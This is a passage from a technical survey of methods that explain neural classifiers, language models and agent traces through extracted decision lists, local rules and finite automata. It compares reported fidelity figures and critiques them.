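These factors don't account for forgetting. At every word, the LSTM's forget gates scale down the existing cell state. If a word adds 0.8 to the cell and the gates at the next two words are both 0.5, only 0.2 of it remains, but β counts the word's full contribution. Murdoch and Szlam therefore define a second score that multiplies each word's contribution by the forget gates at later words.

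Either score can produce rules:

1. Collect every run of consecutive words whose factors for some class exceed 1.1.
2. For each of these phrases, multiply the factors of its words and average the result over all the places where the phrase occurs. Do this for both classes.
3. Divide the larger average by the smaller. The ratio is the phrase's score, and the class with the larger average is its label.
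4. Sort the phrases by score. To classify a new text, find the first phrase on the list that the text contains and return its label.

In the tiny example, "not worth" gets a score of 2.72/0.37, or about 7.4, and the label "negative". The result is a decision list with one literal per line. An investigator needs the network's gates to build the list and can then apply it with only a text search.

Murdoch and Szlam tested the lists on Yelp reviews, single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), and WikiMovies, where a network reads Wikipedia articles to answer questions about films. For WikiMovies, each pattern ends in a slot for the answer, as in "written by ___". The table gives the accuracy of the LSTM and of three lists. The last list was built by scoring words with gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a word's vector.

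| Data | LSTM | Phrases, with forgetting | Phrases, without forgetting | Phrases from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.3% | 86.5% | 81.2% | 65.0% |
| Film review sentences | 87.3% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 68.0% |
| WikiMovies | 80.1% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 57.4% |

Accounting for the LSTM's forgetting helped on the Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, but not on single sentences, which are too short for an LSTM to forget much. The phrases are not a substitute for a good classifier, since an earlier model that used only which words occur scored 82.6% on the film sentences.

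The paper describes the WikiMovies patterns as approximating the LSTM with less than 6% error. That figure is the difference between the two models' accuracies, so the models may disagree far more often. For the two-class tasks, the limits given earlier imply that the phrases and the LSTM agree on 82% to 91% of the Yelp examples and 64% to 89% of the film sentences.

Some of the failures are easy to understand. "Gets the job done" is a sensible sign of a positive review, but one critic wrote, "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental". The LSTM correctly classified this as negative. The list labeled it positive because it stopped at the first phrase it found and never got to "sleepy". Weighted rules like RuDi's would at least let other words in the sentence outweigh the phrase.

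### From single words to skipgrams

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, also use gradients, but build the rules' conditions from them. For each document, they take the class that the teacher predicts and compute how the teacher's output for that class would change if each word's input value rose slightly. They multiply this gradient by the word's value and keep only the sign, which is +1 if the word supports the predicted class, −1 if it counts against it, and 0 if it is absent (or, rarely, has no effect). RIPPER, a standard rule learner, then learns rules that predict the teacher's answers from these signs.

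The teacher was a small feedforward network that sorted newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. Its input recorded which words a post contained and how prominent they were, but not their order. The rules reached a macro-F1 fidelity of 0.80. When a rule assigned a topic, the network assigned the same one 95% of the time on average, but the rules missed about 31% of the posts that the network put in a topic. One rule for electronics has nine conditions, eight of which require a word such as "medication" or "key" to be absent, so it identifies electronics posts mostly by ruling out the other topics. The 0.80 is somewhat optimistic because RIPPER's results varied a lot with its settings and random seed, and Sushil and colleagues kept the rules that best fitted the network's predictions.

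The same team then built UNRAVEL, which explains recurrent networks and replaces single words with *skipgrams*, ordered word patterns that may have gaps. Sushil, Suster and Daelemans (2021), in *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers*, argue that most explanations of recurrent networks point to important pieces of the input without showing how the pieces combine. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, the 2020 version of the work, describes these steps:

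1. Use gradients to measure how important each word is to the teacher's prediction.
2. Form skipgrams of one to four words, skipping up to two words. "No sign of infection" contains the skipgram "no infection", for example.
3. Sort the importance of the skipgrams into five levels.
4. Give the levels to PART, a program that learns decision lists, with the teacher's predictions as the labels.

PART grows part of a decision tree, turns the leaf that covers the most examples into a rule, removes those examples, and repeats the process on the rest. A condition in the finished rule list concerns how important a skipgram was to the teacher in that text, not just whether it was present.

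Gaps are useful in ordinary language because they let one pattern match both "no infection" and "no sign of infection", which mean the same thing. They are less suitable for the security model, which flags a g only when it comes immediately after a p. The skipgram "p, then g" matches the model on 26 of the 27 three-event strings, failing only on p o g, which is better than any rule based on counts. But in a history of 50 events with one p and one g, a skipgram with up to two skips would flag 144 of the possible placements, while the model flags only 49. A two-event phrase with no gap would match the model exactly.

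The main test of UNRAVEL used synthetic notes about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers labeled the notes with a rule they chose, so they knew what a correct explanation should look like, although the network may have learned a slightly different rule. UNRAVEL's macro-F1 fidelity was 98% to 100%, compared with 76% to 84% for the baseline.

Results on real text were mixed. UNRAVEL reached 97.9% with 16 rules when the data included hospital discharge notes, but only 77.3% with 196 rules when the notes were left out. Discharge notes sum up a patient's stay, so they presumably use a few stock phrases to state what the classifier detects. On film reviews, UNRAVEL scored 80.2%, compared with 70.3% for Anchors, a method that explains one prediction at a time.

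### Conditions that may contain the answer

These comparisons may overstate UNRAVEL's performance, because its conditions come from the gradient of the teacher's predicted output. The data that the rules use to predict the teacher's answer therefore already depends on that answer. This is an inference from the method's design, not a reported result.

A simple teacher shows how the answer could leak. Suppose it adds up a weight for each word in a review and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. The word "film" has a weight of 0.01, which is almost nothing. When the teacher predicts "positive", the gradient is that of the positive output, and "film" gets a small plus sign because it nudges that output up. When the teacher predicts "negative", the gradient is that of the negative output, and the same word gets a minus sign. Two rules then match the teacher on every review that contains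 "film":

- If "film" supports the prediction, answer "positive".
- If "film" counts against the prediction, answer "negative".

The rules have perfect fidelity, but they point to a word that the teacher barely uses. The presence or absence of "film" alone would not help a learner predict the teacher's output.

The 2018 paper nearly acknowledges this when it notes that its transformed inputs "already encode some information about the network's performance". *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves a related result for methods that score feature importance. An explanation computed for the predicted class can leak that class and make it look more likely than the features shown justify.

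It is unclear how much of UNRAVEL's fidelity comes from such a leak. The leak can't explain all of it, since a complete leak would also have pushed fidelity close to 100% on the film reviews and on the hospital data without discharge notes. Real recurrent networks aren't simple sums, so the sign of a word's gradient can vary with its context. A skipgram also leaks nothing in texts where it doesn't occur, and most skipgrams are rare. But even a partial leak makes the ten-point lead over Anchors hard to interpret, because Anchors' rules depend on words alone.

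Two checks would help. The first is to compute every gradient for the same class, say "positive", whatever the teacher predicts. In the example, "film" would then get a plus sign in every review, so its sign would give no information about the teacher's prediction. The second is to keep UNRAVEL's skipgrams but replace their importance levels with "present" and "absent". If fidelity stayed high, the patterns rather than the importance levels would explain it.

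The design has a practical consequence as well. To apply an UNRAVEL rule to a new text, someone has to run the teacher, note its prediction and compute the gradients, and by then the teacher's answer is known. Murdoch and Szlam's phrases need none of this. An investigator who wants to explain a teacher usually has it at hand, so the rules can still be a useful summary of which phrases mattered in which cases. They are just not a student that predicts the teacher from its input, which is what fidelity normally measures. (Rules that read the teacher's internal signals openly, including skipgram rules for parts of a transformer, have their own section later.)

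### Anchors: a rule for one prediction

UNRAVEL's 196 rules suggest that a decision list for a whole text classifier is either long or inaccurate. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for a rule that explains one prediction rather than the whole model. An *anchor* is a set of conditions that the input meets and under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction, even if the rest of the input changes. An LSTM rated "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor for that prediction is the pair of words "not" and "bad".

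The definition depends on a way of generating variations on the input. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the words in the rule and randomly replace the others with similar words of the same grammatical type. Two quantities describe a rule:

- *Precision* is the share of variations satisfying the rule for which the teacher gives its original answer. An anchor needs at least 95%.
- *Coverage* is the share of all variations that satisfy the rule.

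A rule that lists every word of the sentence has perfect precision but covers almost nothing, so the search looks for the anchor with the highest coverage. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. Estimating precision takes many queries to the teacher, so the algorithm repeatedly compares the rule that looks most precise so far with the rival that could still be more precise, and queries the teacher on one variation for each. It stops when the rival can't be more precise by more than a set tolerance.

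In a study, 26 students saw explanations and then predicted what a model would do with new inputs, or answered "I don't know". One task used a model that answers questions about a picture.

| Explanation seen | Share of questions attempted | Correct among those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 61.5% |
| One LIME explanation | 71.5% | 57.5% |
| One anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% |

LIME, which gives each word a weight, made people more confident but no more accurate. With anchors, which are rules, people attempted fewer questions and got most of those right, because they could see when a rule didn't apply. But on a task about people's incomes, participants who had seen two explanations were right 89.9% of the time with LIME and 87.4% with anchors.

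The drawback of anchors is low coverage. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, a randomly chosen anchor applied to about 5% of cases. Ribeiro and colleagues' method can select a small set of anchors that together cover as many cases as possible, and ten of these covered about 50%. Anchors get worse near the teacher's cutoff, where almost any change to the input flips the prediction. For example, the income model placed one person just above the cutoff, with a probability of 57%, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input, although this should be uncommon.

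This further complicates the film-review comparison, because a fidelity score for the whole model requires a way to choose anchors, settle conflicts between them and handle reviews that no anchor covers. Anchors was not designed to do this.

### Adding positions to local rules

When applied to text, Anchors also doesn't test whether the positions of words matter. To explain why the security model flags p g o, for example, Anchors can hold the p and the g in place and vary the last event. The model flags all three results, so {p, g} has a precision of 100%. But a reader will probably take the rule to mean "contains a p and a g", the counting rule that did no better than never flagging anything. The variations never moved the two events apart, so the search could not detect that their positions matter.

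In *ReX*, Liu and Zhang (2025) found the same problem with an LSTM sentiment classifier. The LSTM rated "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative. Anchors explained both predictions with the same two words, "never" and "fails".

ReX changes two parts of an existing explanation method and keeps its search algorithm. First, it adds conditions on the position of a word, such as "*only* is the second word or later", and on the distance between two words, such as "*fails* comes exactly one position after *never*". Second, it generates more varied inputs by deleting words and swapping pairs of words, so that word positions differ between examples. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Zhang (2022) considered shuffling the words completely, but warned that it would be hard to fit a simple explanation to such varied inputs.

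The security model flags p g o. Swapping the last two events gives p o g, which the model clears, so having a p somewhere before a g is not enough for a flag. Swapping the first two gives g p o, which the model also clears. Both results fit the condition "some g comes immediately after some p", which is the model's actual rule for histories of any length.

Liu and Zhang applied ReX to Anchors for five sentiment classifiers and for a recurrent network that detects anomalies in heart recordings.

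| Teacher | Precision, Anchors | Precision, with ReX | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, with ReX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.7% | 86.5% | 1.9% | 10.8% |
| BERT | 82.6% | 84.0% | 2.5% | 12.1% |
| T5 | 81.7% | 84.0% | 1.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-2 | 82.0% | 82.5% | 8.1% | 10.3% |
| Llama 2 | 79.2% | 80.2% | 1.8% | 10.4% |
| Anomaly detector | 90.4% | 89.1% | 4.6% | 8.7% |

Average coverage roughly tripled, from 3.3% to 10.7%, while precision hardly changed. Coverage here means the share of variations on one input that a rule applies to, so even the better rules apply to only about a tenth of the sentences that resemble the original. Some of the gain may come from how the experiment defined the ordinary conditions, which required a word to stay at its original position in the sentence. Deleting an earlier word could therefore make a rule stop applying. The anchors of Ribeiro and colleagues only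 required the word to be present.

ReX also improved LIME and Kernel SHAP, a related method that fits a weighted sum. On BERT, LIME's explanations predicted the model's answer for 68.2% of variations, up from 55.8%, and Kernel SHAP's for 83.8%, up from 58.0%. DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through BERT's internals, reached 60.8%. DecompX only assigns weights to individual words, so a test that changes word order puts it at a disadvantage. Still, the result suggests that an explanation built with suitable literals and black-box access can predict a model better than one built with unsuitable literals and full access.

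The user study found the largest effect. Nineteen computer science students saw explanations of the LSTM's predictions for five sentences and guessed its answers on ten variations of each. Their guesses were right 48.3% of the time with ordinary anchors, which is about chance, and 87.3% of the time with ReX. They were also willing to guess more often with ReX (68.8% of the time, up from 43.9%). On one of the five sentences, only 18.1% of the guesses made with ordinary anchors were correct, so the anchors misled people. The variations came from ReX's own generator, which moves words around, and such sentences are less common in ordinary text. Unlike the study of MUSE, this one rightly marked the guesses against the network itself.

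The extra conditions add some computing time with small teachers. Explaining one LSTM prediction with LIME took 4 seconds with them, up from 0.15. With Llama 2, however, ReX cut the time to find an anchor from 613 seconds to 277, because the search often found a good rule sooner.

Each of ReX's position conditions relates at most two words, partly because people find more complicated relationships hard to follow. A rule can combine several such conditions, but these rules still couldn't describe some teacher models. For example, if a model flagged an account whenever the number of password changes was odd, no short list of positions and distances would describe it for histories of every length. An exact description would have to track whether the count so far was odd or even while reading the sequence from start to finish.

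## Finite automata as rules for whole sequences

A finite automaton can exactly describe the model that flags accounts with an odd number of password changes. It needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and starts in "even so far". Each password change (p) switches it to the other state, and any other event leaves it where it is. The automaton flags the account if it is in "odd so far" when the history ends.

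The original security model, which flags a g immediately after a p, needs three states:

| Current state | Next event is p | Next event is g | Next event is o |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Start*: no pair yet, and the last event was not p | go to *waiting* | stay | stay |
| *Waiting*: no pair yet, but the last event was p | stay | go to *found* | go to *start* |
| *Found*: a pair has occurred | stay | stay | stay |

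Only the state *found* means "flag". On p o g, the automaton moves from *start* to *waiting*, returns to *start* and stays there, so it clears the account. On p p g, it moves to *waiting*, stays there for the second p, and then moves to *found*, so it flags the account.

Each entry in the table is an if-then rule, such as "if the state is *waiting* and the next event is g, go to *found*". The rules in earlier sections apply once to a whole sequence, while these apply at every event. They preserve order because the state carries forward the information about past events that later steps depend on. Nine entries replace the 49 fixed-position rules required for a fifty-event history, and they work for histories of any length.

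Automata have limits too. They read symbols from a fixed list (the *alphabet*), so an investigator has to sort amounts of money into bands first. They also can't count without limit. No finite automaton can check that brackets match at every depth of nesting, because it would need a new state for each extra level. Computer scientists call a set of strings a *language*, and the languages that finite automata can recognize are the *regular* languages.

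### Dividing up the hidden state

A recurrent network also updates a state after each event, but its state is a list of numbers rather than one of three names. Early extraction methods therefore group these lists into a manageable number of states. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a version that Omlin and Giles published in 1996. It divides the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into a grid of cells. The method starts from the cell that holds the network's initial state, feeds in each possible event, records which cell the network moves to, and repeats this from every new cell. Each cell it reaches becomes a state of the automaton, and a single hidden state represents all the others in that cell.

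Suppose the security model has two hidden numbers, which are (0.1, 0.2) at the start, (0.8, 0.3) after a p, and (0.7, 0.9) after a p g pair. Cutting each range at 0.5 puts these three situations in different cells, and the search recovers the three-state automaton. But if a long run of o's raises the first number to 0.6, the network's state lands in the cell for histories that end in p, even though a g should now have a different effect. A finer grid could separate the two cases, but it would have more cells.

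The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. With two intervals per unit, 8 units give 256 cells and 50 units give more than 10¹⁵. Omlin and Giles demonstrated the method on networks with 8 hidden units. When Weiss and colleagues tried it on their own networks, it did not produce a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and could follow almost no sequence of 1,000 symbols to its end. They often matched the network on more than 99% of the sequences they could follow, but perhaps only because nearly every hidden state had its own cell.

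Clustering avoids the grid by grouping hidden states that the network has visited. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested clustering on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark of small regular languages over 0 and 1. Grammar 4, for example, accepts strings that don't contain 000, and grammar 5 accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The teachers were *second-order* networks, in which the input multiplies the hidden state, so each symbol has its own transition weights.

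The method runs the network on many strings, sorts the hidden states into *K* clusters, and keeps the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol. A standard algorithm then merges states that behave identically. If *K* is too small, hidden states that should be separate share a cluster, and the same symbol seems to lead to different states at different times. A larger *K* is safer because merging removes most of the extra states. Wang and colleagues trained ten networks for each grammar and tried 13 values of *K* on each. The automaton was fully correct on the test strings in 100% of runs for grammar 1, 50% for grammar 3, and 75% on average.

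Some of the incorrect automata were more accurate than their networks. Two networks with only nine hidden units had learned grammars 3 and 4 perfectly on short strings. As strings grew to 200 symbols, these networks made more and more mistakes, while the automata extracted from them made fewer and fewer. As explanations, the automata therefore don't show that the networks do worse on long strings.

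*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, applied the same clustering to five kinds of recurrent network, with 130 extractions for each kind on each grammar. On the easier grammars, every kind yielded some correct automata. On grammars 5 and 6, second-order networks still yielded some, but LSTMs and GRUs yielded none, even though all the networks had reached 100% accuracy on their training data. Grammar 5 is hard because changing any one symbol of an accepted string makes the string invalid, so the network can't ignore any position. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gates in LSTMs and GRUs can distinguish nearby hidden states, which clustering by distance would merge.

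### Learning an automaton by asking questions

The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query instead of starting from the hidden states. A *membership query* checks whether the teacher accepts a given string. An *equivalence query* checks whether a complete candidate automaton matches the teacher on every string. If it doesn't, the reply must include a *counterexample*, a string on which the two differ.

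With the security model as teacher, L* first asks about the empty string and the three single events. The model clears all of them, so L* proposes an automaton with one state that clears everything. Suppose the counterexample is p g. This shows that p and the empty string are not interchangeable, because adding a g leads to a flag after p but not after nothing. L* now records two answers for each string, one for the string as it is and one for the string with a g added:

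| String | Answer | Answer with g added | Other strings with the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | clear | clear | g, o, p o |
| p | clear | flag | p p |
| p g | flag | flag | p g p, p g g, p g o |

Each row becomes a state. To find where an event leads, L* appends it to the row's string and looks up the result. For example, p o has the same answers as the empty string, so an o leads from *waiting* back to *start*. This produces the three-state automaton after membership queries on 17 different strings.

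Every pair of rows differs on a string that the teacher has answered. An automaton that merged two rows would contradict at least one of those answers, so any exact description needs at least as many states as L* has found.

A neural network can easily answer a membership query by classifying the string. But it can't answer an equivalence query, and testing it on every string is impossible because there are infinitely many. The automaton and the network can be compared on random strings, but finding a difference can take a long time if they rarely disagree.

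### Finding counterexamples with a second automaton

Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries using a second, rougher automaton, which they build by dividing the network's hidden states into cells. They feed both automata the same events and record which L* state goes with which cell. They also check the network's output as they go. If the network flags a string that the L* automaton clears, or the reverse, that string is a counterexample.

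A different kind of conflict arises when one cell is paired with two L* states. Suppose L* has proposed the correct three-state automaton, but the hidden states after o and after p share a cell. The search pairs this cell first with *start* and later with *waiting*. A g leads to a flag from *waiting* but not from *start*, so the L* automaton predicts that the network will flag p g and clear o g. The rougher automaton has only one state for both histories, so it must give p g and o g the same answer. The method runs both strings through the network:

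- If the network flags p g and clears o g, the L* automaton is right, and the cell is too coarse. The method splits it by fitting a *support vector machine*, a standard classifier, to separate the two hidden states.
- If the network gives any other answers, the L* automaton is wrong about at least one string, and that string becomes the counterexample.

The method resolves every conflict by checking the network, so it never returns a false counterexample and never splits a cell without evidence that it needs splitting. It starts with a single cell, regardless of the number of hidden units, and most splits add just one more. This avoids the exponential growth of the fixed grid, but starting so coarsely could make the method accept a trivial automaton. Weiss and colleagues therefore supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start. They also make the first split much finer than the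 rest, cutting along up to ten hidden dimensions to create as many as 1,024 cells.

### What the queries uncovered

Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU on each Tomita grammar and recovered the correct automaton from all seven in under two seconds each, including grammars 5 and 6, on which clustering had failed with GRUs. Although the two teams trained different networks, this suggests that clustering caused the earlier failures, not the GRU design. On harder, randomly generated languages, the method recovered the exact automaton behind the training data in 36 of 54 experiments with GRUs and LSTMs.

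They then trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognize balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. Both networks were perfect on about 44,600 training strings, with up to 11 levels of nesting. The table compares the new method with a version of L* that looks for counterexamples among random strings. Each extraction had a time limit of 400 seconds.

| Network | Search for counterexamples | Agreement with the network on its training strings | Deepest nesting handled correctly |
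|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | second automaton | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | second automaton | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

Random sampling almost never produces deeply nested, balanced strings. For the GRU, random search found only two counterexamples, the second after 32.6 seconds. The new method found ten, most of which let L* learn one more level of nesting. One of the last was an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepted despite its perfect training score.

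One LSTM, trained to recognize simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random search found no mistakes in 400 seconds.

The method never produced a useful automaton for this network. After 178 seconds L* proposed one with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next round of refinement ran out of time. L* never proposes more states than an exact description needs, so any automaton that matches the network exactly must have at least 134 states. The LSTM had therefore not learned the short rule that its test score suggested.

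A simple description may still be possible when L* fails. L* is built for exact learning, so it treats every irregularity as part of the language. If a network follows a three-state rule except on a few hundred odd strings, L* could keep adding states even though the three-state automaton would be an excellent summary. An investigator who only needs high fidelity on real accounts may do better to stop early and measure how often each proposed automaton agrees with the network.

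### Why a finished search is not a proof

The search stops when it finds no more conflicts between the two automata. Weiss and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that either automaton matches the network. The rougher automaton follows only one hidden state from each cell, and others in the same cell may behave differently later. In one of the 54 experiments, the search accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

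*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) gives a clearer example, adapting the method to small transformers. One of its languages was *parity*, strings with an odd number of 1s, which is another form of the odd-number security model. In two of three runs, the search found the correct two-state automaton within a quarter of a second. But the transformers followed that rule only on fairly short strings. At the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings, the extracted automata agreed with them 49.6% of the time on average, no better than guessing. The automaton described the rule the researchers had tried to teach the transformers, and only a test on long strings revealed that the transformers did something else.

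Comparing two finite automata is much easier. If automata with *m* and *n* states differ at all, they differ on some string shorter than *m* + *n*. So if an investigator knew that the security model behaved like an automaton with at most five states, agreement on all 3,280 strings of up to seven events would prove that the three-state automaton was exact. The corresponding limit for a network is too large to be useful, because a hidden state of 100 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²⁰⁰ possible values.

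In theory the problem is even worse, because idealized recurrent networks that calculate with exact fractions can simulate any computer program. One could therefore design a network that runs one step of a program for each event it reads and flags the account once the program has stopped. Checking whether this network is equivalent to an automaton that never flags an account would require deciding whether the program ever stops, which no general procedure can do. Real networks round their numbers, so equivalence can be decided in principle, but no known method can do this reliably for networks of a realistic size. Adriaensen and Maene call equivalence queries "generally intractable". They also note that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of labeled strings is NP-hard, whereas L* takes only polynomial time if something else answers its equivalence queries.

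### Automata that give probabilities

A language model gives a probability for each possible next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting a string. A *probabilistic deterministic finite automaton* does the same. It moves between states like an ordinary automaton, but each state holds a list of next-symbol probabilities. For example, the probability that the next symbol is a gift-card purchase might be 0.3 in one state and 0.02 in another.

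L* can't learn such an automaton directly from a neural network, because almost every history gives slightly different probabilities and L* would make each history a separate state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, therefore treat two histories as equivalent if, for every continuation tested so far, their probabilities differ by no more than a set tolerance.

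With a tolerance of 0.1, a probability of 0.10 matches 0.18, and 0.18 matches 0.26, but 0.10 does not match 0.26. The algorithm therefore has to form groups of histories in which every pair matches, rather than merging all histories linked by a chain of matches into one state. It then has to split any group whose members lead to different groups after the same symbol.

The algorithm also compares the probability of each next symbol given the history, not the probability of the whole string. If every event had a probability of one half, a particular history of 50 events would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. If the algorithm compared whole-string probabilities, all long histories would fall within any reasonable tolerance of one another, and the automaton would treat them alike.

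This version answers equivalence queries by sampling strings from the network and the automaton and checking every prefix, instead of using the earlier method's more directed search. Weiss and colleagues report that it often predicted the next symbol better than *spectral* extraction, which builds a weighted automaton by factorizing a table of the network's probabilities. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) concludes that learning with tolerances is "not yet well understood".

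Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) applied a related algorithm to GPT-2, an early large language model, in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far too many for a readable table of transitions, so the team restricted it to a few continuations. To look for bias, they compared its probabilities for ten subjects, such as medicine and engineering, after "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in".

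The results varied considerably with a setting that controls how GPT-2 splits text into tokens. One value keeps "medicine" as a single token, and the other splits it into "med", "ic" and "ine". The learned automaton therefore describes GPT-2 together with the permitted words and the way they are split, and an investigator who reports only the automaton could mistake an effect of the setting for a bias of the model.

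### Extraction from transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that it passes from one item to the next, so it is less obvious what to divide into cells. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer's answers and its final internal representation. They then extract an automaton from the recurrent network with the method of Weiss and colleagues. Their teachers were BERT-type transformers trained on 16 regular languages. On eight of these, the automaton matched the transformer on every test string. Results on the others were mixed, as these examples show:

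| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Automaton's agreement with the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammar 3 | 92.2% | 97.3% |
| Tomita grammar 5 | 53.1% | 75.7% |
| Tomita grammar 6 | 50.2% | 76.0% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 99.6% |

Zhang, Wei and Sun consider agreement of around 70% a success because it is well above 50%. But a transformer that hasn't learned the language may give the same answer most of the time, and an automaton with a single state could then also reach 70% agreement.

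The parity figure is also puzzling. The intermediate recurrent network agreed with the transformer only 49.9% of the time, so the automaton must disagree with the network it came from on about half of the strings.

For the languages that the transformers failed to learn, the automata had around 30 states, although the languages themselves usually need fewer than ten. Zhang, Wei and Sun see this as evidence that the transformers had memorized particular sequences. The large size could also come from L* adding states to fit irregular answers, or from errors in the intermediate network.

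Adriaensen and Maene argue that the intermediate network is unnecessary. They treat the transformer's activations just before its output as its state after reading a string, and divide these activations into cells. They extract *Moore machines*, automata whose states can have any label, not just "accept" or "reject". Their transformers had one layer and internal vectors of only 16 numbers, and they trained three on each of seven languages. For five of the languages, they recovered the target machine in all three runs, usually in about 0.2 seconds.

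Extraction was most useful when training had gone wrong. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings made entirely of 1s, the transformers didn't learn to reject strings that contain a 0. On a test with both kinds of string, their accuracy over the last ten positions was zero. The extracted machine matched the transformers perfectly, and it explained their failure because it had no state for rejected strings.

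Even in these small settings, transformers often learn a language almost exactly. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained transformer language models on three languages defined by automata. The models learned two perfectly, but their prediction accuracy on the third never exceeded 98.3%. The automaton that defines this third language would be a good summary of the model, but an automaton that copied the model exactly would need extra states to reproduce its errors.

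Nested structure is a more basic obstacle. With one kind of bracket, an automaton only has to track how many are open, so ten levels of nesting take 11 states plus one for errors. With two kinds, such as round and square brackets, it also has to track the order in which they opened, which takes 2,047 states plus one for errors. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) notes the same exponential growth for a broader class of nested grammars, and shows how a deep transformer can avoid it by processing one level of nesting at a time. For such a transformer, a perfectly faithful automaton could be too large to read.

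### Automata from the actions of AI agents

Recent work also builds automata from records of AI agents, which are language models that complete a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) collected such records from twelve public datasets and reduced each step to one of 6 to 42 activities. Their automata have between 7 and 43 states and take a fraction of a second to build. The automata could follow on average at least 99.7% of the steps in new records, and they rejected nearly all records whose steps had been shuffled.

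These automata are small because they have one state for each activity, plus a starting state, and so record only the last step. For the security model, the states besides the starting state would be "last event was p", "last event was g" and "last event was o". The histories p g o and o would then end in the same state, although the model flags one and clears the other.

The automata are still useful for monitoring, since features computed from them predicted which tasks would fail with an AUC of up to 0.94. They are weaker as explanations of a particular language model, because they summarize recorded behavior and no one tested them by querying the model. In one set of customer-service tasks, a single automaton perfectly matched the records of four different language models. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the pattern of steps more than the model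 does. If so, we can learn little from the automaton about how the models differ.

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a learning algorithm that can remember more than the last step. They first have a language model sort an agent's raw commands into categories, because they consider learning from the raw steps "likely infeasible" in all but trivial cases. The resulting automaton is readable, but its symbols depend on how another opaque model classifies the commands.

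## Rules over signals read from inside the teacher

Most of the rules so far test something in the input, such as a count of payments, a phrase or the next event. Such rules fail when no short list of input conditions matches what the teacher responds to. For example, a language model trained to detect toxic comments may flag an insult that contains no word on a list of insults. Gao and colleagues fitted a student to such a classifier using tests for 16 particular words. The student's fidelity was 61.0%, compared with 57.2% for always giving the teacher's most common answer.

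Some recent methods therefore drop the black-box requirement and build rules from *internal readouts*, which are named signals computed from the teacher's activations. These are still if-then rules, but checking whether a condition holds requires running the teacher, as with UNRAVEL's gradients.

*NEUROLOGIC* does this with single neurons. For each neuron in a chosen layer, it finds the threshold with the highest *purity*, which is the share of a class's inputs at or above the threshold plus the share of all other inputs below it. Purity ranges from 1 for a useless neuron to 2 for a perfect one. The method keeps the best neurons for each class and fits a small decision tree to the conditions "this neuron is above its threshold". On the MAGIC benchmark, it reached 90.8% fidelity with six clauses, while an older layer-by-layer method needed 392 clauses for 87.4%.

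A reader can't interpret a condition like "neuron 212 is above 0.7" on its own. *NEUROLOGIC* links such a condition to the text by masking keywords one at a time and recording which ones, when masked, change the condition from true to false. This method can only find keywords that someone thought to try.

### When internal access makes the search easier

Looking inside the teacher can make rules faster to learn, as well as giving them a richer vocabulary. Learning a decision tree from answers alone is computationally hard, but *Towards a theory of model distillation* proves that using the teacher's activations can make this much easier if the teacher behaves exactly like a small tree and encodes the tree's paths simply.

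Write φ(*x*) for the list of all the network's activations on input *x*. For every path *S* that starts at the top of the tree, there must be weights **w**, not too large, such that

**w** · φ(*x*) = 1 if *x* meets every condition on *S*, and 0 otherwise.

In the tree for three-event accounts, one such path is "event 2 is p and event 3 is g". The algorithm doesn't know the tree, so it has to discover the paths:

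1. List every single condition as a candidate path.
2. For each candidate, fit a weighted sum of the activations and check whether it predicts when the conditions hold. Drop the candidate if it doesn't.
3. Extend each survivor by one more condition and test again, down to a chosen depth.
4. Assemble the surviving paths into the tree that agrees best with the network.

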